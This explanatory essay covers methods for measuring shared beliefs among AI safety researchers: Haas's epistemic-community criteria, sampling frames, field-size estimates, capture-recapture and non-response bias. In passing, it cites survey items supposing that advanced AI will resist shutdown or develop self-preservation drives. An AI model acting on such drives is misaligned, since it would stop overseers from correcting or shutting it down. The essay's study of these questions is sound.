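# Empirical methods for measuring shared beliefs among AI safety researchers

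## What counts as a shared belief, and what can be observed

AI safety researchers work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They publish papers, sign joint statements and advise governments, and outsiders often talk about them as one group with one message. Whether that is fair depends on whether they share enough beliefs to be treated as one body of experts, which is an empirical question. Scholars have tried to answer it by using questionnaires, mapping who writes papers together, and reading forum posts, interviews and submissions to governments.

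People in AI safety dispute the field's basic terms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, examine a simple account on which AI safety includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems, and argue that it fits badly with how the field's members think and talk. Alignment, as Navaie (2026) defines it in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems acceptably compatible with human values. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects or control. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means roughly a system as able as people across most intellectual work, but each study sets the threshold to suit its purpose. For a survey of 111 AI experts, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on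 Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, set it at AI that outperforms the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

### Haas's four criteria

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in an abstract on the website of Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, already write of an "AI safety epistemic community". The phrase has a definition behind it. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, wanted to explain how governments coordinate policy on problems they do not understand, such as threats to the ozone layer. His explanation gave a large role to networks of experts. An epistemic community, as he defines it, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge about it. Its members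 have in common:

1. Normative and principled beliefs, which give them a value-based reason to act. In AI safety a candidate would be the belief that even a small chance of human extinction justifies large costs to avoid it.
2. Causal beliefs about what produces the central problems of the domain, from which members work out which policies would lead to which outcomes. A candidate: very capable AI systems will tend to resist shutdown.
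3. Notions of validity, meaning the group's own criteria for weighing and validating knowledge. A candidate: tests on today's models count as evidence about tomorrow's.
4. A common policy enterprise, which Haas spells out as a set of common practices directed at a set of problems, presumably from a conviction that human welfare will gain. A candidate: getting outside testers into the companies that build the most capable models.

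Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from other groups by the combination of things their members share. Interest groups and social movements share values but not causal beliefs. Members of a discipline may share causal approaches and a body of accepted knowledge, but not normative commitments. Economists as a whole therefore form a profession, while Keynesians, who bring their own views to a concrete set of projects, could form an epistemic community. Haas adds a test of behaviour. If members of an epistemic community met anomalies that undermined their causal beliefs, they would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. This is probably the most demanding idea in the article, and researchers cannot observe such a withdrawal with a questionnaire completed in one afternoon.

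Under this definition, shared beliefs can be false and members can still argue with one another. Haas says his main concern is the political influence of such groups, not the correctness of their advice, and he expects members to have intense internal debates on the way to a new consensus. In the same special issue, Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, described the American arms control community as several factions with common ground against various rivals. Disagreement among AI safety researchers therefore does little to settle whether they fit the definition, and Haas gives no figure for how much agreement is enough. Later work has not obviously supplied one. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, judged that the concept had hardly evolved since 1992 and that most studies had been limited to groups of scientists.

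### What "shared" can mean

The most obvious definition of a shared belief is one that most people report when asked, but a mild statement can get majority agreement because people interpret it differently. Field asked respondents to rate nine statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement (a Likert scale), and 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, so if everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. Most respondents were academics. The few AI safety researchers averaged 4.71 out of 5 on the statement about concern, but all nine averages Field reports for them are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered.

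Researchers can also give identical answers because they rely on the same source. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), conducted with AI safety researchers in 2023 and 2024, the interviewer asked people to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. This precaution makes sense because ten researchers who defer to one respected colleague produce the same tally as ten who worked the matter out separately, but provide only one independent opinion.

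Answers may instead be correlated, even when respondents agree on little. Field's respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own and that people can always turn them off. Those who expected drives for self-preservation to emerge tended to want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field interprets this as two world views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The respondents share a structure of disagreement, in which one answer helps to predict another. It may help only a little, since Field linked two beliefs once their correlation reached 0.25, which amounts to about 6% of variance in common. Correlations don't measure agreement, because they can be perfect in an evenly divided sample and are absent when everyone gives the same answers. They also don't establish that people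 fall into two camps, since a single scale from relaxed to worried would produce much the same correlations.

Researchers can also misjudge what their colleagues believe. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had predicted that over 80% of a group of researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and three research institutes would assign more than 10% probability to the claim that unsolved technical safety problems will permanently and drastically reduce the value of the future. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports that when he ran a survey with a similar question, 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted that description did so, or about 58%. The sample was small, and Bensinger attributed part of the gap to shifts in the field since 2017, but he had still overestimated how many of his colleagues held this view. *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, on the Effective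 Altruism Forum, likewise reports that many people its organisers talked to have "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stands. Such misjudgments matter when asking whether safety researchers form one body of experts, because a majority who think they are a minority may never speak up.

Researchers may also work and cite as if they agreed, regardless of what they would say on a questionnaire. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, linked authors in AI safety and AI ethics who had written papers together. They prefer joint papers to citations because they consider co-authorship the most direct evidence of collaboration and of engagement with a colleague's research agenda. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 people, about 22% of those in the dataset. They did not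 survey the people in the network, so any shared beliefs have to be inferred from who wrote papers together.

### From criterion to observation

Each of Haas's criteria needs a stand-in, something that an investigator can record. Each stand-in also invites a characteristic mistake.

| Criterion | Something observable | Method | Main wrong inference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared values | Statements about what matters, who bears responsibility and which risks are worth taking | Questionnaires; coding of interviews and forum posts | People who put the same risk first do so for the same moral reasons |
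| Shared causal beliefs | Ratings of causal claims; probabilities of outcomes | Questionnaires and expert panels | Matching numbers come from matching accounts of how a catastrophe would happen |
| Shared tests of validity | The evidence that authors offer, and the work they cite | Coding of papers; citation networks | A common practice is a standard that everyone endorses |
| Common policy aim | Joint statements and submissions to governments | Comparison of policy texts; discourse networks, which link speakers by the claims they both support or both reject | A text that everyone could sign states what each signatory believes |

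Values and causal beliefs are easy to confuse, because people can express either by saying "I think this risk is serious". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) partly separates them. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel of 272 experts answered in rounds and saw a summary of the group's earlier answers. The study treats disagreement over responsibility as largely normative. More data would not settle whether infrastructure providers should answer for risks from many interacting AI systems, because that depends on how one weighs near against distant causes. On severity, the experts' median estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, a difference in belief that the medians alone would not have shown.

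*Why They Disagree* (2025) addresses the same problem by classifying disagreements about AI risk. Across 7,477 pairs in the debate about existential risk, 37% of disagreements concerned causal models and 25% concerned forecasts. If disagreements had matched the mix of premises in the debate, those shares would have been 29% and 11%. Disagreements about values made up 16%, close to the share expected from that mix. If the classification is right, Haas's causal criterion is harder to meet in this debate than the one about values. But the figures describe the debate as a whole, and disagreements among AI safety researchers may be distributed differently.

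Tests of validity are harder to observe, partly because the usual academic markers may mislead. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, so journal peer review may be a poor guide to what they accept as proof. In Navaie's pilot sample of ten alignment papers, nine discussed limitations or remaining risks in substance, but none cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim. Navaie did all the coding alone, and with only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval for the zero result extends to 27.8%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not show whether alignment researchers think such checks are unnecessary or want them and have nobody to do them.

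It is also possible to agree about the danger and differ about how to study it. In the survey for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), sociotechnical researchers said that they did research on human subjects significantly more often than technical and governance researchers did. Yet the three groups rated the severity of AI risks in close alignment, with some exceptions. (This is suggestive at most, since someone who never runs a study with human subjects may be quite happy to accept the results of one.)

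Documents that announce agreement on the policy aim are easy to find. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) went to a steering committee and all conference participants, then went through several rounds of revision so that it would set out "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". That process removes or softens whatever people object to, so the text is good evidence of what the participants could accept together, but weaker evidence of what any one of them would have written alone. Haas's criterion also requires common practices, and signing a document does not show that the signatories share them.

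### Joint papers and common words

Joint papers don't establish that their co-authors share beliefs, although they are public and can be studied without a survey. People write together for many reasons. They may work in the same laboratory, have the same supervisor or need each other's skills, and two people can build a test of a model's honesty while disagreeing about whether dishonest models could ever threaten humanity. Haas thought collaboration could reveal an epistemic community if the collaborators had a common policy agenda, worked in different countries and had no material interest binding them together. Two employees of one AI company do not meet these conditions. In his research on Mediterranean pollution, Haas also found that several groups of natural scientists allied themselves with the ecological epistemic community while holding only some of its causal beliefs and policy concerns.

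A lack of joint papers is also an unreliable sign of disagreement, since researchers who agree entirely may work on unrelated topics. Citations are ambiguous too, because authors cite work to attack it as well as to build on it. Co-authorship and citation links are also easy to confuse. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) credits Roytburg and Miller with finding high homophily (the share of links that join members of the same group) in citations, but they studied co-authorship.

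That same paper argues against relying on vocabulary. It says that "alignment" covers competing technical ideals, among them "social judiciousness" and "takeover avoidance", and that nobody can measure the disagreement well before separating them. A program that counted the word across a thousand abstracts would record one common concern where there may be several. The paper offers no survey or citation counts of its own. It answers that objection by arguing that the conceptual work has to come first, which is also why it calls Roytburg and Miller's practical proposals for unifying the literatures premature. The warning about word counts seems right, but the argument for waiting is less persuasive, since interviews and surveys are one way to discover that people mean different things.

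People can also hold a belief without knowing the technical term for it, and an analyst who searched their writing for the term would miss them. In Field's survey, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation. Yet 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% accepted something close to the idea while barely knowing the term.

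Haas proposed a more direct way to tell members from non-members, which is to check whether the key variables and equations in their models agree. This may work for atmospheric chemists, but it is circular as a way to measure agreement, since people selected because they agree will turn out to agree. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, has a similar problem. He makes membership depend on shared concerns, with no formal steps for joining, and concludes that a precise definition of the community is impossible. A study of what AI safety researchers believe has to select them by something other than their beliefs.

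## Deciding who belongs to the population

Anyone surveying AI safety researchers first has to build a sampling frame, which is a list or rule that determines who can take part. These researchers don't need a licence, so there is no licensing register to start from, as there is for doctors. Few universities have a department for them, many work in companies or small non-profits, and some publish mostly in forum posts.

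The closest thing to a register is Rice's *AI Watch*, a website that tracks people and organisations in the field. Rice describes a listing as mostly a "sociological indication" that those listed have ties to the AI safety communities and claim to be working on safety. A listing does not certify that they are competent, or even that their work makes AI safer.

The borders with AI ethics, security and governance are also in dispute, and two inventories from 2025 draw them differently. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (Arb Research, 2025) covers technical work intended to stop future AI systems from having large unintended bad effects, and leaves out misuse, policy and strategy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) also counts work on misuse and policy, so its field includes civil servants at the European AI Office, whom Arb Research's definition excludes. It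 lists AI security start-ups as well as the AI Now Institute, which many people would place in AI ethics.

### Eight ways to draw up the list

| Frame | Whom it includes | Whom it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authors at machine-learning conferences | Academics and company researchers who publish through peer review | Authors of forum posts, policy reports and unpublished company work |
| Authors whose papers match keywords | Anyone who uses the field's vocabulary, including its critics | People who do the same work under another name |
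| Authors of a hand-picked canon | People whose work the investigator considers central | Newcomers, and traditions the investigator doesn't read |
| Staff of safety organisations | Full-time researchers, often with managers and support staff | Most university researchers, and safety staff in organisations with a broader purpose |
| Fellowship alumni | People whom a training programme selected, usually early in their careers | Senior researchers who entered before such programmes existed |
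| Forum readers | Researchers, but also students, donors and hobbyists | Researchers who get their news elsewhere |
| Event guests | People whom the organisers know and who can travel | People without an invitation, a travel budget or a visa |
| Self-described safety researchers | Anyone who accepts the label | People who do the work and reject the label, or have never thought about it |

Filters that seem routine can remove most of a population. Roytburg and Miller dropped authors with only one paper, many of whom were presumably students and newcomers. Those who remained had probably had more time to pick up their colleagues' views.

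Staff lists have a different gap because they leave out people who work on safety elsewhere. A reader who does technical safety research at a university told McAleese that some people work more or less entirely on safety without calling it that or joining a safety organisation. McAleese accepted that he had used the staff of safety organisations as a proxy for the field. He gave the example of an "LLM researcher" (someone who studies large language models, the technology behind chatbots) who divides the week between ordinary benchmark tests and new alignment methods, and whom his count leaves out. A questionnaire that asked respondents whether they were AI safety researchers would quite possibly miss that person too.

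Events add a further layer of selection, because organisers who want a productive meeting may not invite the people most likely to derail it. This is a reason for some caution about conference texts like the Singapore Consensus.

An investigator can also write to people known to do the work. For *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, Bensinger contacted about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Someone who has spent years in a field may well be better at identifying who does serious work in it than a keyword search would be. But another investigator couldn't reproduce such a list, and it tends to omit people its compiler doesn't know.

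### How much of the field a frame can miss

Coverage error is the gap between the people in the frame and the people the study claims to describe. When the result is a percentage, the error is:

error = share of the field missing from the frame × (percentage among people in the frame − percentage among people missing from it)

Suppose a sampling frame misses half the field, and 80% of the people in the frame agree with a statement but only 50% of the missing people do. Even if everyone in the frame answers, the study will report 80% agreement when the true figure is 65%. There would be no error if both groups agreed at the same rate, but that is hard to check without data on the missing people. An investigator can at least estimate how many people are missing, which requires an estimate of the size of the field.

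McAleese estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025, roughly 600 technical and 500 non-technical. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one full-time equivalent but would be two survey respondents. He used Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, to find organisations, then visited their websites. The LessWrong version of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* adds that he looked at team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's output before making what he calls an intuitive guess. That version has slightly different totals, 604 technical and 500 non-technical, and a reader had meanwhile noticed that one organisation appeared twice.

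Not all of these people are researchers, so 1,100 is the wrong population for a study of researchers' beliefs. Of the 489 people in McAleese's table of non-technical organisations, 161 work for organisations that McAleese classed as research, 223 for governance organisations and 79 for advocacy organisations. Some governance organisations do a good deal of research, but the table also includes Pause AI's campaigners and the staff of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker.

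Some entries are probably too high. McAleese counted 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, and a researcher there replied that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. A commenter on his previous count, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, looked at the five people on the same centre's relevant page and found that one already appeared under another institute and another did not seem to work on safety.

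The omissions look larger, though. Readers named universities and Chinese research institutes as missing, and McAleese, answering *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, suspected that safety work in academia had outgrown the new organisations connected with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. One reader of the LessWrong version noticed that McAleese kept revising his figures for past years upwards, and inferred that the current figure might be too low by 50–100%, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a cruder model, which assumes that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so the reader's correction may be too large.

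Safety researchers at companies are the hardest to count. In a March 2026 column for Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to*, Parmy Olson reported that the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai had found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. McAleese's two lists have 105 people at the first three companies and nobody at xAI. For Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 and McAleese listed 40. Six months of hiring may explain some of the gap, but Glass.ai also used a much wider definition, searching public profiles for anyone who might make AI safe to use, including temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws). Three of the companies said Glass.ai's figures were too low but declined to supply better ones.

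Even 373 may be small compared with the number of people who shape how models behave. Arb Research estimated that iterative alignment alone had more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". Iterative alignment is the routine adjustment of models by optimising their output, which the companies' post-training teams do. Including those engineers as safety researchers would nearly double McAleese's count of the technical field, and most of the people added would be working to make a commercial product behave well. Their spread of opinions probably differs from that of the staff of a safety non-profit.

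An older estimate shows how much the count depends on who is included. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, gave about 400 people at the end of 2022, with a 90% interval from 200 to 1,000. It combined three methods, whose averages for technical work were 196, 580 and 267. The method that produced 580 explicitly allowed for relevant work in universities, which probably accounts for much of the difference. The geometric mean of the three is about 312, and the same calculation for governance and strategy gives about 107, for a total of roughly 400. The three methods were not independent, since one of them reworked McAleese's earlier numbers. More recently, 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* gives a figure of "only a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI, which is a looser category.

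These figures all go out of date as the field grows. McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year to the number of technical staff. At that rate, a complete list of names would miss nearly a third of the field after two years, even if nobody on it had left.

### Estimating the people on no list

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake without draining it. They catch some, mark them and put them back, and later catch a second batch. If a quarter of the second batch carry marks, then the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish. Capture-recapture estimation applies the same reasoning to two lists of people. Let n1 be the number of people on the first list, n2 the number on the second and m the number on both. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, m / n2, serves as an estimate of the share of the whole population on the first list, n1 / N. Setting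 the two equal gives:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose list A has 400 people who have written safety papers, list B has 300 people who have attended safety events, and 100 people are on both. The estimated population is 400 × 300 / 100 = 1,200. The two lists together contain 600 different people, so about 600 more are on neither.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In a small field this is hard to believe. People who publish get invited to events, and people meet their co-authors at events. Suppose the population really consists of two groups:

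| Invented population | Size | On list A | On list B | On both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Well-connected researchers | 600 | 300 | 180 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 1,200 | 100 | 120 | 10 |
| Total | 1,800 | 400 | 300 | 100 |

The totals for the lists are the same as before, so the formula again gives 1,200, but the true number is 1,800. An investigator who has only the two lists can't tell the two situations apart. The formula gives the right answers, 600 and 1,200, when applied to each group separately, because the lists are independent within each group. But this requires knowing who is well connected, which is rarely recorded.

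The same example shows why merging lists doesn't produce a fair sample. The merged list contains 390 of the 600 well-connected researchers and only 210 of the 1,200 others. If 80% of the first group and 40% of the second believed something, a survey of everyone on the merged list would report 66%, but the true figure would be 53%.

Dependence between the lists can also raise the estimate. Company employees and university staff rarely appear on each other's lists, and an overlap of 20 people instead of 100 would raise the estimate from 1,200 to 6,000. If forum pseudonyms or variant transliterations hide 20 of the 100 matches, the estimate rises from 1,200 to 1,500. The estimate also excludes anyone who could never appear on either list, such as an engineer whose employer publishes nothing about the work.

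Capture-recapture requires names, so investigators couldn't apply it directly to McAleese's tables, which contain headcounts. Lists of names that came from the same contacts would be little better, because they would overlap too much. McAleese, for example, thanks Ryan Kidd of MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, for sharing data on organisations, and his inventory also includes MATS. Sharing data this way is sensible for compiling a long list, but it can create that excess overlap. A third list, compiled separately, would let the investigator test whether some pairs of lists overlap more than others.

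### Frames that produce their own findings

A frame can also determine the result before anyone answers a question. For example, 1,000 engineers might test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and 600 of them might think that AI could cause a catastrophe. An investigator who defines safety researchers as people who test models will find that 60% of them hold this belief, but one who also requires concern about catastrophe will find that 100% do.

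Few investigators would openly select people by the belief they want to measure, but it is easy to do a milder version of this by accident. Suppose that half of the worried engineers read a certain forum and only a tenth of the others do. A survey of its readers reaches 300 worried engineers and 40 unworried ones, and finds 88% agreement. The sample overrepresents worried engineers even though belief was not a criterion for inclusion.

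The 80,000 Hours estimate counted only time spent on work that seemed related to reducing potentially existential risks. That was reasonable for showing how few people work on the problem. It would be close to useless as a sampling frame for a survey on whether AI poses an existential risk, since people seldom devote themselves to preventing something they think impossible. Arb Research's definition has a weaker form of the same problem, because it refers to what the work is intended to prevent.

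Purpose is hard to leave out of the definition altogether, because without it "AI safety researcher" might include anyone who makes software more reliable. The better remedy is to ask about questions the definition doesn't settle. People who all accept that a catastrophe is possible can still disagree over whether its probability is 1% or 90%, how it would happen and which policies would help. Agreement on those questions would be a finding and would bear more directly on Haas's criterion of shared causal beliefs.

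Circular sampling frames can also create the appearance of disagreement. If an investigator sorts researchers into "safety" and "ethics" groups by the harms they write about, a finding that the two groups worry about different harms only reflects how they were sorted.

### Narrow or broad

The case for a narrow frame is that expertise matters. An engineer who has never considered whether a model might resist shutdown adds little information by guessing. A survey with a broad frame may therefore find confusion where specialists have a settled view. A narrow frame is also practical, because an investigator can find and contact a hundred people by name.

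A commenter on the 80,000 Hours estimate objected that counting only people who work "directly" on existential risk ignores many researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from theirs. The commenter also said that there is little consensus on which work reduces the risk, and that some of the existing consensus probably comes from an insular community. The point about insularity is the more serious one for studying shared beliefs. If insularity produces agreement, a survey whose sampling frame includes only the insular group will find plenty of agreement but no evidence of where it came from.

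A broad frame seems the better default, provided that the investigator records enough about each person to pick out narrower groups afterwards. An investigator who later prefers a narrower definition can drop the respondents who don't meet it, but one who started with a narrow frame has no data on anyone outside it. A broad frame can still yield too few specialists to analyse, as in Field's survey, which included only a handful of AI safety researchers. To avoid this, the investigator has to invite specialists at a higher rate than everyone else, then give their answers correspondingly less weight in the overall totals.

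A study should give readers enough detail to rebuild its frame, including the inclusion rule, the date, and the sources and languages searched. It should also state how many people came from each source and how many appeared in more than one. McAleese's readers had to ask in the comments how he found his organisations, and one of them also asked for his guidelines on what counts as AI safety. Worked examples would help, such as whether the study counts a post-training engineer at OpenAI or a lawyer at the Ada Lovelace Institute. A study should say how many listed people it contacted, because non-response is a separate problem from leaving people off the list. It should also report its main result under at least one other plausible definition of the field. If agreement falls from 85% to 60% when university researchers are included, knowing about that drop is probably more useful to a policymaker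 than either number.

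## Who joins the field and who answers the survey

An investigator with a complete list of AI safety researchers would still face two problems. First, people who think AI could cause a catastrophe are more likely to take a job preventing one, so the people on the list differ from the engineers who chose other work. Second, most people on the list usually don't answer the survey, and those who do may hold different opinions from those who don't.

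Some studies have both problems. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom talked openly about human extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledged that it had recruited through its own contacts, that mainly people with something to say had agreed, and that safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that such views exist inside the companies, but they don't show how common the views are.

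### Selection into the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) traces how the field's ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Someone who finds the case for AI risk unconvincing has little reason to seek the advice or enter the competitions. Navaie's summary of the same research mentions a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, which could also make it harder for a sceptic to join.

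Why people joined the field does not matter to someone who only wants to describe what its members believe. A minister who wants to know whether AI safety researchers will support a proposal needs to know only how many of them hold the relevant belief. Their reasons for joining do matter when someone argues that the risk must be serious because 90% of the people who study it for a living think so. An invented example shows why this is weak evidence. It compares a world in which the risk is serious with one in which it is slight, and assumes that the arguments convince more engineers in the first.

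| | Risk is serious | Risk is slight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers who consider the arguments | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Engineers who find them convincing | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Convinced engineers who enter the field (5%) | 200 | 50 |
| Unconvinced engineers who enter the field (0.1%) | 6 | 9 |
| Agreement within the field | 97% | 85% |

The field looks close to unanimous in both worlds, with 97% of safety researchers convinced by the arguments in the "serious" world and 85% in the "slight" world. Learning that a randomly chosen safety researcher is convinced therefore favours "serious" by only 97 to 85. Learning the same about a randomly chosen engineer would favour it by four to one, because 40% of engineers are convinced in the "serious" world and 10% in the "slight" world. Most of the information is in the number of engineers who considered the arguments and did not join the field, and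 a survey of the field does not include them.

Everyone the interviewer approached for *Big Picture AI Safety* was already at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, so their agreement on that point was guaranteed. This selection doesn't mean that safety researchers are wrong, and it doesn't affect the quality of their arguments. Their agreement is stronger evidence on questions that had little to do with why they joined the field, such as whether a particular technique for detecting deception works.

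The engineers who stay out are not a neutral comparison group either, because their average level of worry falls slightly whenever a worried engineer moves into safety. People may also go into AI because they have high hopes for it, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

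This kind of selection is hard to separate from the effect of learning about the subject. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents who had thought a lot about the issue gave a median probability of 9% to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. The paper allows for both explanations, since thinking presumably improves people's predictions but worried people also think more. (One of its tables shows a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group and 34% of the second giving more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the 5% median that the paper reports for that outcome in both groups.) An investigator could partly separate the two effects by surveying the same people before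 and after they studied the arguments, or by comparing researchers who joined out of worry with those who joined because the work was interesting.

Attending an event can be a form of selection. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that an audience at Harvard gave a mean probability of 50.5% to extinction or severe disempowerment before the event. AI researchers answering a similar question in 2023 gave 16.2%. Self-selection probably explains part of the difference, but the Harvard question also had slightly different wording and a different answer format, and more than two years of AI progress separated the two surveys.

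### What the people who don't answer could change

Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ from those who were asked and did not. For a mean or a percentage, the formula has the same form as the one for coverage error:

bias = (1 − r) × (mean of responders − mean of non-responders)

Here r is the response rate, the share of invited people who answered. In Field's survey it was about 10%, and the 77% agreement about catastrophic risks is among those respondents only. Nobody knows what the other 90% thought. If half of them agreed, the true share would be 0.1 × 77 + 0.9 × 50 = 52.7%, nearly an even split, and the bias would be 0.9 × (77 − 50), or about 24 percentage points.

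A survey with a low response rate can still be unbiased, since non-responders may agree as often as responders. But without an assumption about the non-responders, the data support only a very wide range. With a 10% response rate and 77% agreement among responders, the true share would be roughly 8% (0.1 × 77) if no non-responders agreed and roughly 98% if they all did. The gap between these bounds always equals the share of people who didn't answer, here 90 points.

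The bounds show how much of a conclusion depends on the assumption about non-responders, though nobody seriously expects the truth to lie at either end. Field's majority would not hold among everyone invited if fewer than 47% of the non-responders agreed, which is plausible. If 77% of responders agree, at least 65% of those invited must have answered to guarantee a majority in the whole group. An investigator who thinks that between 50% and 80% of the non-responders agreed can report a range of 53% to 80% for everyone invited, and readers can argue about that assumption.

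Bounds are much more informative when few people are missing. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the project behind the 2023 survey, applies them to people who started the questionnaire, about 95% of whom finished it. Grace calculates that the median probability of an extinction-like outcome would still be 5% even if the least worried people were the ones who dropped out or skipped the question. That seems right, but the reasoning doesn't extend to the 85% of invited people who never took part. When more than half of the answers are missing, they could move the median almost anywhere.

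Some surveys have no overall response rate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* could calculate one for only two of its recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 invited experts completed the survey. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, had 53 responses, but recipients may have forwarded the invitation to people the organisers never contacted. Field's 10% response rate is an average across several groups, so the rate among safety researchers, most of whom came from one fellowship, could be quite different.

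### Why volunteers don't have a margin of error

News reports often attach a margin of error to a percentage. For 77% of 111 people, the usual 95% formula gives 1.96 × √(0.77 × 0.23 / 111), or about 8 percentage points. The formula describes how much the result would vary across repeated random samples from the same population, so it assumes that respondents were selected at random. Volunteers decide for themselves whether to take part, so a survey of them doesn't meet the assumption behind the 8-point margin.

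A larger sample would make the investigator more confident in the wrong number. With ten times as many volunteers, the margin of error would shrink to 2.5 points, but if the same kinds of people answered, the result would still be 77% and the bias would still be 24 points. If 17 people were chosen at random and all of them answered, the result would be within about 24 points of the truth roughly 95% of the time.

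A margin of error is appropriate in a volunteer survey for comparing groups of respondents that were assigned at random. AI Impacts, for example, randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions, so a margin of error can be used when comparing answers to those versions. It doesn't account for how the people who ignored the invitation would have answered.

### Getting more people to answer

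Paying respondents could reduce bias, mainly by attracting people who have no particular interest in the topic. Before the main 2023 survey, AI Impacts offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts made the same offer to everyone invited to the main survey. But $50 presumably means more to a doctoral student than to a senior researcher at an AI company, so payment may bring in more of the people who were already likely to answer.

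In the forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader suggested inviting a random 4,000 people instead of everyone and offering them about $100 each. The reader estimated that the original payments cost $138,000. At $100 each, the same money would pay for 1,380 responses, or 35% of the 4,000, and the bounds would narrow from 85 points to 65. It is unknown whether $100 would persuade that many people to respond, but this looks like a better use of the money than getting more responses from people who answer readily.

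Concentrating on a few non-responders can be even more efficient. An investigator could choose 60 people at random from the 90% who ignored a survey like Field's and telephone them until nearly all had answered. If 55% of the 60 agreed, the estimate for the whole group would be 0.1 × 77 + 0.9 × 55, or 57%, give or take 11 points. Reporting a margin of error would be legitimate here because the 60 were chosen at random.

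Neutral invitations are meant to stop people from deciding whether to take part based on their opinions. In 2023 AI Impacts' invitation described the survey's subject only as "the future of AI progress", though it also linked to past surveys and named some of the organisers. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, but few can have left because the survey mentioned human extinction, which came up no earlier than the third page. Neutral wording would probably achieve much less with AI safety researchers, who could often guess the subject from the sender's name.

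Grace concedes that safety researchers are probably more likely than others to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of responders had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given little or very little, the median probability of an extinction-like outcome was 5%, the same as for all responders. This is strong evidence that enthusiasts alone didn't produce the result, but weaker evidence that non-responders agree, since someone who has hardly thought about AI risk but still responds may take it more seriously than someone who doesn't respond.

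In the 2024 round, AI Impacts also asked non-responders why they hadn't responded. Only 12 out of tens of thousands gave a reason, and two of them mentioned consequences they expected from such research and wanted to prevent. Those 12 are volunteers too, and Grace points out that "no time" may mean that someone would have found the time if they had been more concerned.

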